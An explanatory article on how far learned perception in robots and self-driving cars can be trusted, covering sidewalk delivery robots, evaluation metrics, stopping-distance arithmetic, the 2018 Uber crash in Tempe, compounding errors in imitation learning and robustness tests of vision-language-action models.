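# Trust in Learned Robot Perception and the Danger of Prediction Errors

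## What robots predict and what it means to trust a prediction

Robot perception is the part of a robot's software that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including where the ground is, what is on it and how far away those things are. Programmers once wrote most of the rules for this by hand. Learned predictors now do much of this work. These are models, usually neural networks, fitted to large numbers of examples, that take in a camera image or other sensor reading and output an estimate. A prediction in this sense need not be about the future. The label "pedestrian" on a patch of an image is a prediction, and so is a distance in metres estimated from a photograph, because in both cases the model infers something that the sensor did not measure. The robot then moves based on the estimate, and if the estimate is wrong, it may hit someone, damage property or wreck itself.

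### From camera image to wheel command

Sidewalk delivery robots are a convenient example because they are small, fairly simple and already numerous. Serve Robotics has about 2,000 of them carrying Uber Eats and DoorDash orders in seven US cities, according to ABC7 News' *Your future delivery order in SF might be dropped off*. *Monocular 3D Occupancy Perception for Robots on Sidewalks via Hybrid 2D–3D Learning* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes WalkOCC, a perception network for robots of this type that uses a single forward-facing camera.

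From a single image, the network estimates what each pixel shows, such as road, curb, wall or pedestrian. It also assigns a probability to each possible distance for that pixel, from 0.2 to 12 metres in steps of 5 centimetres. It then copies the information it extracted from each pixel to every point along the line of sight through that pixel, weighted by the probability that the visible surface lies at that distance. After more processing, the network divides a block of space 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 5 metres high into half a million 10-centimetre cubes, and predicts whether each cube is free or filled with a particular kind of thing.

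*Navigation Concepts*, part of the documentation for Nav2, a navigation package for mobile robots, shows how a description of this sort becomes motion. It centres on a costmap, a flat grid that assigns each cell a cost according to whether it is free, occupied, unknown or close to an obstacle. A planner searches the grid for a path from the robot's position to its goal. A controller then uses a more local map to work out how the robot should move to follow that path, and Nav2 sends the result to the motors as velocity commands. Flattening WalkOCC's cubes into such a grid would complete the chain from camera to wheels. If a pedestrian were missing from the grid, the planner would treat the space they occupy as open sidewalk.

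Driverless cars have long used the same sequence with a few more stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists sensing, localisation on a map, perception, forecasting what other road users will do, planning and control. In this modular design, engineers can debug or replace one stage without rebuilding the rest, and they can inspect what passes between stages.

### What the models estimate

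Object labels are the most familiar output. A model that looks for pedestrians can miss one (a missed detection) or report one who is not there (a false detection), and a single score rarely covers both errors. Tushe and Farooq (2025), in *Vision-based Perception System for Automated Delivery Robot–Pedestrians Interactions*, report precision above 85 per cent on a public set of street videos. Precision is the share of reported detections that are real, so at 85 per cent roughly one in seven is false. It does not measure how many pedestrians the system missed.

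Judging distance is hard for a robot with one camera because a small object nearby and a large one far off can fill the same patch of an image. The model has to rely on regularities in its training examples, such as the usual size of a car. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the return of laser pulses, but it adds cost.

Other models mark the ground where a robot can drive. *Lightweight Machine Learning-Driven Monocular Sidewalk Path Extraction for Embedded Micromobility Navigation* (2026) describes one that identifies the usable sidewalk from a single image and is light enough to run on an ordinary processor. Its developers compared five ways of drawing a path through the marked region and found that simple geometry in the image was faster and more accurate than a more elaborate top-down reconstruction. They ran these comparisons offline, with no robot driving the paths.

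Some predictions concern places the robot's sensors have not observed. Sharma (2024), in *Enhanced Robot Planning and Perception Through Environment Prediction*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, describes a robot in a living room where a sofa blocks its view of the floor behind. A cautious planner avoids unknown floor and takes a longer route. Sharma trained a network to fill in nearby gaps in the robot's map. In a simulated home, the robot recorded camera views from a central position and from points slightly to the left and right. The network learned to use the central view alone to predict the map that all three views produced. On simulated trips to a set goal, the robot with these predictions did about 12 per cent better on a measure of speed than one without them.

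Predicting a future path goes even further beyond what a sensor can record, because the movement has not happened yet. Tushe and Farooq combine a pedestrian's posture with estimated distance to better predict where that person will walk. An optional component of WalkOCC predicts the robot's own path as ten positions over the next five seconds.

### Robots without a separate perception output

Vision-language-action models skip most of these intermediate products. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which reports experiments on a UR5 robot arm, defines them as models that take camera images and a written instruction and directly produce low-level robot actions. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, describe the change as replacing module boundaries that engineers specify with representations that emerge from training. If a modular robot drives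 into a chair, an engineer can open the recorded grid and check whether the chair was in it. A pure vision-language-action model predicts the motion itself, so there may be no grid to check.

The division is less clear in practice than in the definitions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates end-to-end driving models that output only actions from those that developers also train on perception tasks, which produce outputs a person can inspect. WalkOCC falls somewhere in between. Its path component uses the internal features from which the network computes the cubes, rather than the finished cubes, so a correct grid does not guarantee that the path is consistent with it.

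Sources disagree somewhat about how far the field has moved, at least for cars. Nebot and Berrio Perez see a decisive turn to end-to-end networks by 2024–2025. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that classical modular designs still dominate deployed systems and that hybrids are emerging.

### Training data and test data

A learned predictor learns its behaviour from training data, which pairs inputs with the answers the model should give. A training program runs the inputs through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows with the gap between the network's output and the paired answer. It then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. WalkOCC's loss is a weighted sum of the errors in the image labels, the distances, the labelled cubes, and the agreement between cubes and image.

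Developers hold back some examples as test data and score the finished model on them. For labelled cubes the usual score is intersection over union. In the case of pedestrians:

IoU = correct cubes / (correct cubes + false cubes + missed cubes)

A cube is correct if both the model and the reference answer mark it as pedestrian, false if only the model does, and missed if only the reference does. Ma and colleagues report 14.59 per cent for pedestrians, 38.11 for sidewalk and an average of 16.46 across categories, which beat all five rival methods they tested. A network can detect a pedestrian and still score low, because a pedestrian placed 20 centimetres too far back loses much of the overlap with the reference, though a robot would still steer round it. In a separate trial on daytime scenes, enlarging the cubes from 10 to 20 centimetres alone raised the average from 16.25 to 20.52.

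The reference answers can also be wrong. Labelling millions of cubes by hand is expensive, so Ma and colleagues made the training answers by combining another model's image labels with lidar measurements. These answers scored 56.71 per cent on average, and 13.68 per cent for cyclists, against a subset that people had checked. The researchers consider them accurate enough to train on. That seems fair for sidewalk and vehicles, which scored about 80 per cent each, but less so for cyclists, because a network trained on faulty answers can learn the faults.

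Even if all the answers used for scoring are correct, the share of errors on the held-back examples estimates the share of errors only in the population from which those examples were drawn. Ma and colleagues trained one version of their network on daytime scenes from tourist districts. It averaged 18.88 per cent on further scenes of that kind, but the same network averaged 8.61 per cent on tourist districts at night. The daytime score was a sound measurement of daytime performance but a poor guide to performance at night. Researchers call a difference between the conditions of training and those of use distribution shift. Robots in service also meet differences that are less predictable than nightfall. In *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports a Serve co-founder's account of the trouble the company's robots had with baby goats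 and with a move from Los Angeles to Miami Beach.

### Trust as justified reliance

Trust here means relying on a prediction to the degree that evidence of its accuracy justifies. The degree of reliance depends on what the robot does with the prediction. A robot that drives at full speed onto the hidden floor behind the sofa relies completely on its estimate of that floor, while one that creeps forward until its camera has a clear view hardly relies on it at all. Sharma describes a middle course, in which the robot goes faster where the map gives high confidence that the floor is free and slower where confidence is low, so that it can still stop. Whether a model's confidence is suitable for this use is a separate problem. Relying too little on predictions also has drawbacks, such as the cautious planner's long detour.

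A person's trust in a robot is an attitude, and it can be far from what the evidence supports. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot that never causes a hazard can still feel unsafe, for instance because its user could not predict how it would respond to a command. Designers can also influence this feeling directly. Streeter (2026), Serve's head of safety, writes in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* that the company gave its robots expressive eyes to signal intent, and steering that lets passers-by tell the robot's direction from its wheels. Both features may well help people share a sidewalk with the robot, but they don't make its pedestrian detector more accurate.

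The reliability of the whole robot also differs from the accuracy of its predictions. Streeter says that Serve's robots use learned models for perception, but that a rule-based system keeps each robot within set limits, remote supervisors can step in, and engineers chose the robot's weight and top speed with collisions in mind. This is a company's description of its own product, and it gives no error rates. Still, a robot built this way could make many bad predictions in a day without touching anyone. A robot could also estimate a pedestrian's position correctly and still hit them because its brakes failed.

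WalkOCC's results show that prediction accuracy and outcomes can be only loosely related. Despite the low overlap scores, the network's proposed paths ran into an obstacle at only 2.37 per cent of time steps. Ma and colleagues computed this rate on recorded scenes, without sending a robot down the paths. The rate is presumably low partly because much of a sidewalk is empty, and a path down an empty stretch scores well whatever the grid contains.

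### The claim about trust and deployment

In *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, a 2018 paper that grew out of a 2016 robotics workshop, Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues distinguish computer vision, which turns images into information, from robotic vision, which turns images into actions. A wrong label is a nuisance in a photo album but can kill someone in a driverless car. They therefore ask how much to trust the predictions of a deep-learning system (one built on many-layered neural networks) when a misclassification can be catastrophic. They also ask how a robot might estimate the uncertainty of those predictions, and how well such systems handle kinds of objects that were absent from training. They warn that a model can score well on a dataset without solving the underlying problem.

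Sharma argues that the accuracy of learned models depends largely on their training data, and that their ability to generalise, or stay accurate on new inputs, is often in doubt. In robotics, this weakness appears as a sim-to-real gap, a loss of performance when a system trained in simulation is used in the real world. Because a wrong prediction can endanger the robot, the people nearby and the surroundings, Sharma considers trust in predictions "a critical issue for deploying robots in the real world". Sharma therefore builds planners that limit or suspend their use of doubtful predictions.

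The two statements differ in scope. Sünderhauf and colleagues ask about misclassification, a wrong answer about what something is. Sharma's argument covers every kind of prediction, including guesses about hidden floor, where no sensor reading yet exists that could contradict the model. Both statements leave open how much evidence would be enough. "Critical issue" might mean that developers must establish justified trust before a robot goes into service. It might also mean only that they must manage the lack of it, in which case a robot with a poorly understood predictor could operate on the street as long as something else reliably caught its errors.

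## How a wrong prediction becomes physical harm

A wrong prediction can cause physical harm only when the robot acts on it. Whether harm follows depends on the type of error, how the planner uses the prediction, and how much room the robot has left to react when the error is detected.

### What the robot does with each kind of error

When the predictor misses an object, the planner does not account for it, so the robot keeps its normal speed and course until the predictor detects the object or the robot hits it.

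A false detection makes the robot brake or swerve for nothing. On an empty sidewalk this wastes a few seconds, but on a busy road hard braking can cause the car behind to hit the robot, and swerving can put the robot in the path of something real. False detections can also cause harm indirectly, because engineers whose robot keeps braking for nothing have a motive to make it slower to brake.

A wrong label matters when the software uses labels to predict how objects will move. If it predicts that posts stay still and bicycles keep to their lanes, then labelling a pedestrian as either one gives the planner a wrong prediction of where she will be in two seconds. When a person is standing still, the wrong label often makes no difference, because the robot will steer round her in much the same way as round a post.

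When a robot misjudges a person's position, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. The robot will brake early if it places the person too near and late if it places her too far away. Suppose a model with a single camera judges distance from apparent height and mistakes a child 1.1 metres tall for an adult of 1.7 metres. If the child is 30 metres away, the model will place her at about 46 metres.

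The forecast can be wrong even when the label and the position are both right. A car that predicts a pedestrian will wait at the curb keeps its speed, and if she steps off, it no longer has time to slow gently.

### Speed, distance and the time left

The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration once they do. The first term is the ground the vehicle covers before it starts to slow. The second grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it.

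A sidewalk robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a half-second delay before it brakes gently at 2 m/s², stops in about 1.3 metres. A car moving at 43 mph (19.2 m/s), with the same delay and braking at 7 m/s², needs about 36 metres. If both make the same prediction error and first detect a pedestrian 5 metres ahead, the robot stops well short of her, but the car hits her at full speed because its brakes have not yet begun to act.

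Distance matters in the same way for a single vehicle. Suppose a car's detector loses a pedestrian for half a second, and the brakes act as soon as it detects her again. If she was 60 metres away when the detector lost her, about 50 metres remain, and the car needs only 26 to stop. If she was 30 metres away, about 20 metres remain, and the car is still travelling at around 20 mph when it reaches her.

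Average accuracy does not show which errors are likely to cause physical harm. The usual score for labelled cubes gives a wrong cube at the far edge of the map the same weight as one just in front of the wheels. Averages also hide how errors cluster. In a test with 100 pedestrians, each visible in 100 successive images, two detectors could both miss 1 per cent of the appearances and score 99 per cent. If the first misses each pedestrian in only one image, the error hardly matters, because the next image arrives a fraction of a second later. If the second detects 99 pedestrians in every image but never detects the hundredth, a robot relying on it is likely to hit someone.

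### Damage to the robot

The same stopping-distance calculation applies when the robot itself is at risk, but it may have to stop before a drop instead of an obstacle. A map that records obstacles works well for things that stick up from the floor, which a descending staircase does not. A predictor trained mainly to find obstacles can therefore mark the top step as free, and a wheeled robot then drives over the edge. To avoid the fall, the robot must recognise the drop while it still has room to stop.

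Ground can also look passable when it isn't. Wet mud and firm soil may have the same shape and nearly the same colour, and a camera does not measure whether the surface will bear weight. A wheeled robot that acts on a wrong estimate sinks or spins its wheels. A legged robot may step on a surface that gives way and fall, which can break its sensors or joints and injure anyone beside it. Sharma's robot, which predicted the hidden floor behind a sofa, faces a similar risk if there is something on that floor.

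Collisions damage robots too, though often less than they damage people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the crash that prompted the investigation. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car. In another, the test car hit a bent bollard that leaned from a bicycle lane into the car's lane. The report gives no cause, so the software may have missed the bollard, misjudged its position or planned badly around it.

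### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the event from the car's data. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with a laser scanner, radars, cameras and its own driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes, and the car was travelling at roughly 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. The woman, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the central median, at a place with no crosswalk.

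None of the sensors failed. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) from the car. The software then repeatedly changed its label for her and its forecast of her path.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
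| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
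| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from the goal associated with its label and from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already observed it. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. The software gave no goal to an object labelled "other", assumed it would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

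A woman was walking steadily across the road, but the planner treated her as a series of new objects, each either parked or driving along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The delay was meant to give the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or to give the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators that it feared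 false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

When the one-second delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software still could not avoid the collision within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had slowed by about 5 mph on the approach only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

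The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight on this same stretch of road during an earlier lap. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

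Uber had made such a lapse more likely to go uncorrected. Two people rode in each test car until the autumn before the crash, when Uber gave both jobs to a single operator. Its supervisors rarely looked at the video of the operators. People are also poor at watching for failures in a machine that seldom fails. The operator had covered this route 73 times under computer control, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times in all.

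The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB did not include a wrong prediction in the probable cause because it reasoned that a system still under development will make errors, so safe testing depends on the safeguards behind it.

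### How much room the car had

By the stopping-distance formula, the car needed about 26 metres to stop from 43 mph when braking at 7 m/s², so the crash became hard to avoid once she was closer than that. She was 107 metres away when the software first detected her, which agrees well with the roughly 108 metres the car would cover in 5.6 seconds at that speed. If the software had forecast her path correctly at the start, the car would have had about four times the distance it needed to stop.

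In 1.2 seconds the car covered 23 metres, three fewer than it needed to stop even with full braking from the first instant. Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, so the car would take 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². Under both limits, stopping from 43 mph takes about 39 metres, a distance the car covers in two seconds at that speed. The software therefore had to recognise the collision at least two seconds ahead, but at that point it classified the pedestrian as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

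Braking could have greatly reduced the impact speed even if it began too late to stop the car. If the car had braked at a full 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have been travelling at about 15 mph at the point of impact instead of 39 mph. With the limit on how quickly braking force could increase, it would have been travelling at about 34 mph. The police found that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road, which gives a stopping distance of just over 20 metres. In theory, the car could still have stopped in time at that rate, although a delay of a seventh of a second would have used up the margin.

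These figures also assume the woman would have stood still at the point of impact, but a slower car would have arrived later, when she might already have moved out of its path. Volvo simulated the crash with its own factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. The simulated car missed her in 17 of 20 variations of her walking speed and angle, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. It still supports the arithmetic, because Volvo's system began braking only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact.

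### The classifier and the rules around it

The Tempe crash was partly a failure of machine perception. The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian and kept switching between other labels. This may not have been purely a classifier error, however. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the missing pedestrian label to the absence of a crosswalk, which would make it a matter of design. In another, it treats the error as an example of how hard it is to identify objects, and adds that the system could identify pedestrians in general. The two passages are not fully consistent, and the investigators did not publish a test of the classifier alone.

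After the software labelled an object, nearly everything it did followed rules that people at Uber had written or accepted. The rules discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, treated unknown objects as static, assigned no crossing goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, suppressed braking for a second, and ruled out hard braking that would only reduce the force of a collision. Each rule had some rationale. An object relabelled as a bicycle may well need a new forecast, and braking suddenly for something that isn't there is dangerous. But together the rules meant that the software lost the evidence of the woman's movement each time the label changed, and that once it detected the danger, they prevented it from doing almost anything for a second.

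A correct label might have saved her. The software did not assign a crossing goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still have projected her crossing from her measured speed if it had kept the label "pedestrian" long enough. Better rules might also have saved her, even with the same bad labels. If the software had kept her successive positions together, they would probably have shown an object moving sideways into the car's lane, and a planner can avoid an object without identifying it.

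After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, brake without the one-second wait, and brake hard even if that could only lessen an impact. Uber also raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase from 5 to 20 m/s³. In Uber's own simulation using the crash data, a September 2018 version of the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The NTSB notes that this version also contained other changes, so we cannot tell from the simulation which of the fixes would have been enough.

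A developer could have measured the classifier's accuracy correctly and still learned little about the danger, which came from how the planner responded when the labels kept changing.

### Errors that build on one another

The car in Tempe failed to track one person for a few seconds. Other failures grow because the robot's own actions lead it into situations it handles badly. For example, a model may learn to steer by copying a skilled driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly all the training images show the view from there. When the model steers, it makes a small error and the car drifts slightly to the left. The next image shows a view that was rare in training, so the model's next steering command is worse and the car drifts farther.

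Many vision-language-action models depend on imitation learning, which means learning to act by copying demonstrations. Developers usually test such a model on situations that the expert demonstrator met, which assumes that the model will meet similar ones in use. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that this assumption fails because the model's actions affect its later inputs. The paper shows that, in the worst case, the model's total error grows with the square of the task's length.

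Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result in a compact form:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

Here T is the number of steps in the task, and J is the total cost over those steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert in a situation the expert would encounter.

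Suppose a robot has a probability ε = 0.001 of making an error at each step in familiar situations, and its task takes T = 100 steps. If it met only familiar situations, it would make 0.1 errors per run on average, or roughly one error in every ten runs. The bound is εT² = 0.001 × 100² = 10 errors per run. It is higher because it allows for the worst case, in which the robot never recovers from its first error and makes an error at every later step, so the roughly one run in ten that goes wrong could contain up to 100 errors. Doubling the length of the task doubles the expected number of errors in familiar situations but quadruples the bound.

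This worst case need not be typical, but the bound is not large merely because the proof is loose. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence from its own previous output. With the same ε and T, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, nearly fifty times the naive estimate.

If an expert who took over after an error could get back to normal within a few steps, each error does limited damage. The total damage then grows only in proportion to T, as long as developers measure ε in the situations that the learner itself brings about. Ross and colleagues designed a training method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) to meet that condition. The learner performs the task, the expert supplies the right action for every situation the learner encounters, and the learner is trained again on all the data collected. They tested it on a racing video game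 and on Super Mario Bros., where a bad run does no physical harm. A physical robot has to make its early errors in the real world, in a simulator, or under close supervision.

The bound also treats each action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between buttons better than a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a learner choosing from a continuous range will practically never match the expert exactly. In one of their examples, the size of the learner's error shrinks towards zero as the training data grows, but the probability of a mismatch stays at 1, so ε = 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

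They then measured error by size and found that the worst case is much worse than a square. They considered systems that are stable in a strong sense: the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. Even so, there are tasks of this kind in which a simple learner's error in use is at least a constant times

min(1.05^H × ε, cap)

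where H is the number of steps and ε is now the size of error achievable on the expert's data. The cap depends on how sharply the learner's actions can change from one situation to the next. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000. "Simple" here means that the action varies smoothly with the current situation and depends on nothing earlier, apart from random noise that is the same everywhere.

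Errors can grow even in a system where disturbances fade. To prove this, Simchowitz and colleagues construct two possible worlds, each with its own expert, and demonstrations too sparse to tell which world the learner is in. Each expert's behaviour is stable in its own world but would be unstable in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy either expert. Any smooth imitation the learner settles on destabilises one of the two worlds, and small errors there multiply. They also simulated a deliberately difficult system of this type. Plain copying drifted badly, and in the long run applying no control did better than every learned policy they tried.

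The theorem proves that such tasks exist, but not how common they are among real robots. It assumes that the learner isn't given a model of how its world responds to actions and gets no further practice or advice after the demonstrations. Plain copying can work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. If the system is unstable to begin with, like a two-legged robot standing upright, then on some tasks no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid the exponential growth.

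Some techniques already popular in robotics reduce this drift. In the simulation, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, drifted less than plain copying. Action chunking, in which the model commits to four or eight actions at a time, reduced the drift further. But the robot does not respond to new images until a chunk ends. At ten actions a second, a chunk of eight can add up to 0.8 seconds to the delay t in the stopping distance calculation. At 1.5 metres per second, the sidewalk robot could travel another 1.2 metres in that time, nearly doubling its stopping distance.

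## Why learned predictors fail on unfamiliar inputs

A driving model trained to copy a skilled driver can make steering errors that lead it to unfamiliar views. Robots also encounter unfamiliar inputs without making any errors, such as when snow starts to fall, someone leaves a mannequin on the sidewalk, or the operator moves its fleet to another city. Developers are then relying on accuracy they measured on different inputs.

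### What a test score covers

Let P be the distribution behind the training and test data: the probability of each possible pair of an input x and its correct answer y. Let Q be the distribution that the robot meets in use. If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected errors of a predictor f are

R_P(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over pairs drawn from P

R_Q(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over pairs drawn from Q

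Held-back test data estimate R_P, but what happens on the street depends on R_Q. Suppose a predictor is wrong on 2 per cent of familiar inputs and 40 per cent of new ones, and one input in ten is new. Then

R_Q = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.058

The predictor's error rate is 2 per cent in testing but 5.8 per cent in use, and about 69 per cent of its errors in use fall on the unfamiliar tenth of inputs, about which the developers know least. A second predictor that gave the same answers on familiar inputs but was wrong on every unfamiliar one would also have a test error of 2 per cent, but its error in use would be 11.8 per cent. Tests on familiar inputs could not distinguish the two predictors.

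R_P limits R_Q only if the two distributions are close:

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the example it is 0.1, so the bound is 12 per cent, just above the second predictor's error. If TV is close to 1, the bound allows almost any error rate. To calculate the bound, a developer would also need to know Q, which usually requires data from the place where the robot will work.

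Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calls a problem in-distribution when the same process generates the training and test data. All other problems are out of distribution, such as when a self-driving car trained in some cities has to drive in others. Arjovsky points out that nobody can solve out-of-distribution problems without assumptions, because training data provide no information about arbitrary or unrelated inputs. For example, a developer might assume that rain changes how a pedestrian looks but not what counts as a pedestrian.

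### Changed appearance

Weather, light and camera position can change an image without changing what is in it. A person still recognises a pedestrian, but the network receives different pixel values. For example, WalkOCC scored low at night after training on daytime scenes.

Researchers have tested vision-language-action models in more detail, because a simulator lets them change one thing at a time. Many of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects such as bowls and soup cans. *APT* (2026) describes LIBERO as an in-distribution test, because its tasks, objects and instruction style are the same as in training. A high LIBERO score is therefore evidence of a low R_P.

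*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on these tasks, changing seven features separately. The percentages of successful runs given here are for four models that show the range of results.

| Changed feature | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
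| Wording of instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Light | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Only some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were modest. They turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, about as much as a slipped bracket might turn it, but also moved it to as much as twice its normal distance and swung it widely around the scene. The camera figures are averages across all these changes.

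Some of the tolerance for changed light came from a second camera on the robot's wrist. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three models with a wrist camera completed between 43 and 67 per cent of tasks. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell almost to zero.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 disturbances, each at three strengths, in 93,800 simulated runs. The models' success rates ranged from 79 to 97 per cent in undisturbed runs, but fell to between 40 and 63 per cent on average under disturbance. Hiding part of the image reduced success the most, to about a third of the normal rate. Scores on undisturbed tasks poorly predicted the losses, as two models that both started at 95 per cent fell to 57 and 50 per cent.

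Some of the losses are hard to attribute to the disturbances. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5, 28.6 and 2.2 per cent of its normal success under mild, medium and strong motion blur, as one would expect. TBD-VLA kept about 68 per cent at all three strengths. Since strong blur did TBD-VLA no more harm than mild blur, something else in the test set-up may have caused part of its drop.

### New objects and rare combinations

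A detector that chooses from a fixed list of labels has no correct label for an object that is not on the list. It may give the object the nearest label it has, or miss the object entirely. Serve's delivery robots had this kind of trouble with baby goats. Few robots will encounter a goat, but a city contains many other things that are just as unlikely. Engineers call these rare situations the long tail.

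Suppose there are 1,000 rare situations and each occurs once in 100,000 encounters. If developers train on 100,000 encounters, the chance that a particular situation is missing from the data is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37

Suppose there are 1,000 different rare situations, each occurring on average once in 100,000 encounters. A training set of 100,000 randomly sampled encounters would contain no example of about 370 of them. A robot with 1,000 encounters a day would meet about ten rare situations a day, including three or four that were missing from its training data. A test set of 10,000 encounters would help little in finding the problem, because it would contain no example of about 900 of the situations.

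Familiar things can also occur in unfamiliar combinations. If rain affects one encounter in 100, a person carrying a ladder appears in one in 1,000, and the two are independent, then they occur together in one encounter in 100,000. A network that handles each one alone may still fail when they occur together.

Fei and colleagues tested this on OpenVLA-OFT by applying changes in pairs, with 2,000 runs per pair. If two changes acted independently, each would remove the same fraction of successes whether or not the other was present. With the figures in the table, image noise and a new layout together would then leave a success rate of 76.7 × 77.1 / 97.1, or about 61 per cent. Success rates for the tested pairs were consistently lower than this kind of calculation predicts.

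*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which covers 17 models and 42 kinds of change, reports a larger effect. Five models each succeeded in 70 to 99 per cent of runs under single changes, but in only 9 to 13 per cent under certain combinations of those changes. This result calls for some caution because the test used eight tasks, and succeeding at only one of them would give 12.5 per cent. Such similar results from five different models could mean that the combinations made the other seven tasks practically impossible.

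### When the correct answer changes

In the cases so far, the inputs changed but the rule connecting an input to its correct answer did not. That rule can change too. On flat ground, a camera at height h can estimate the distance to a person's feet from their angle θ below the horizontal:

d = h / tan θ

Suppose a network learns to estimate people's distance using images taken 1 metre above the ground, and an engineer then mounts the camera at 0.8 metres. A person whose feet appear at the angle below the horizon that used to correspond to 10 metres is now 8 metres away. A network that has learned the old relation between angle and distance still outputs 10 metres, so the robot brakes late, even though each image may look normal.

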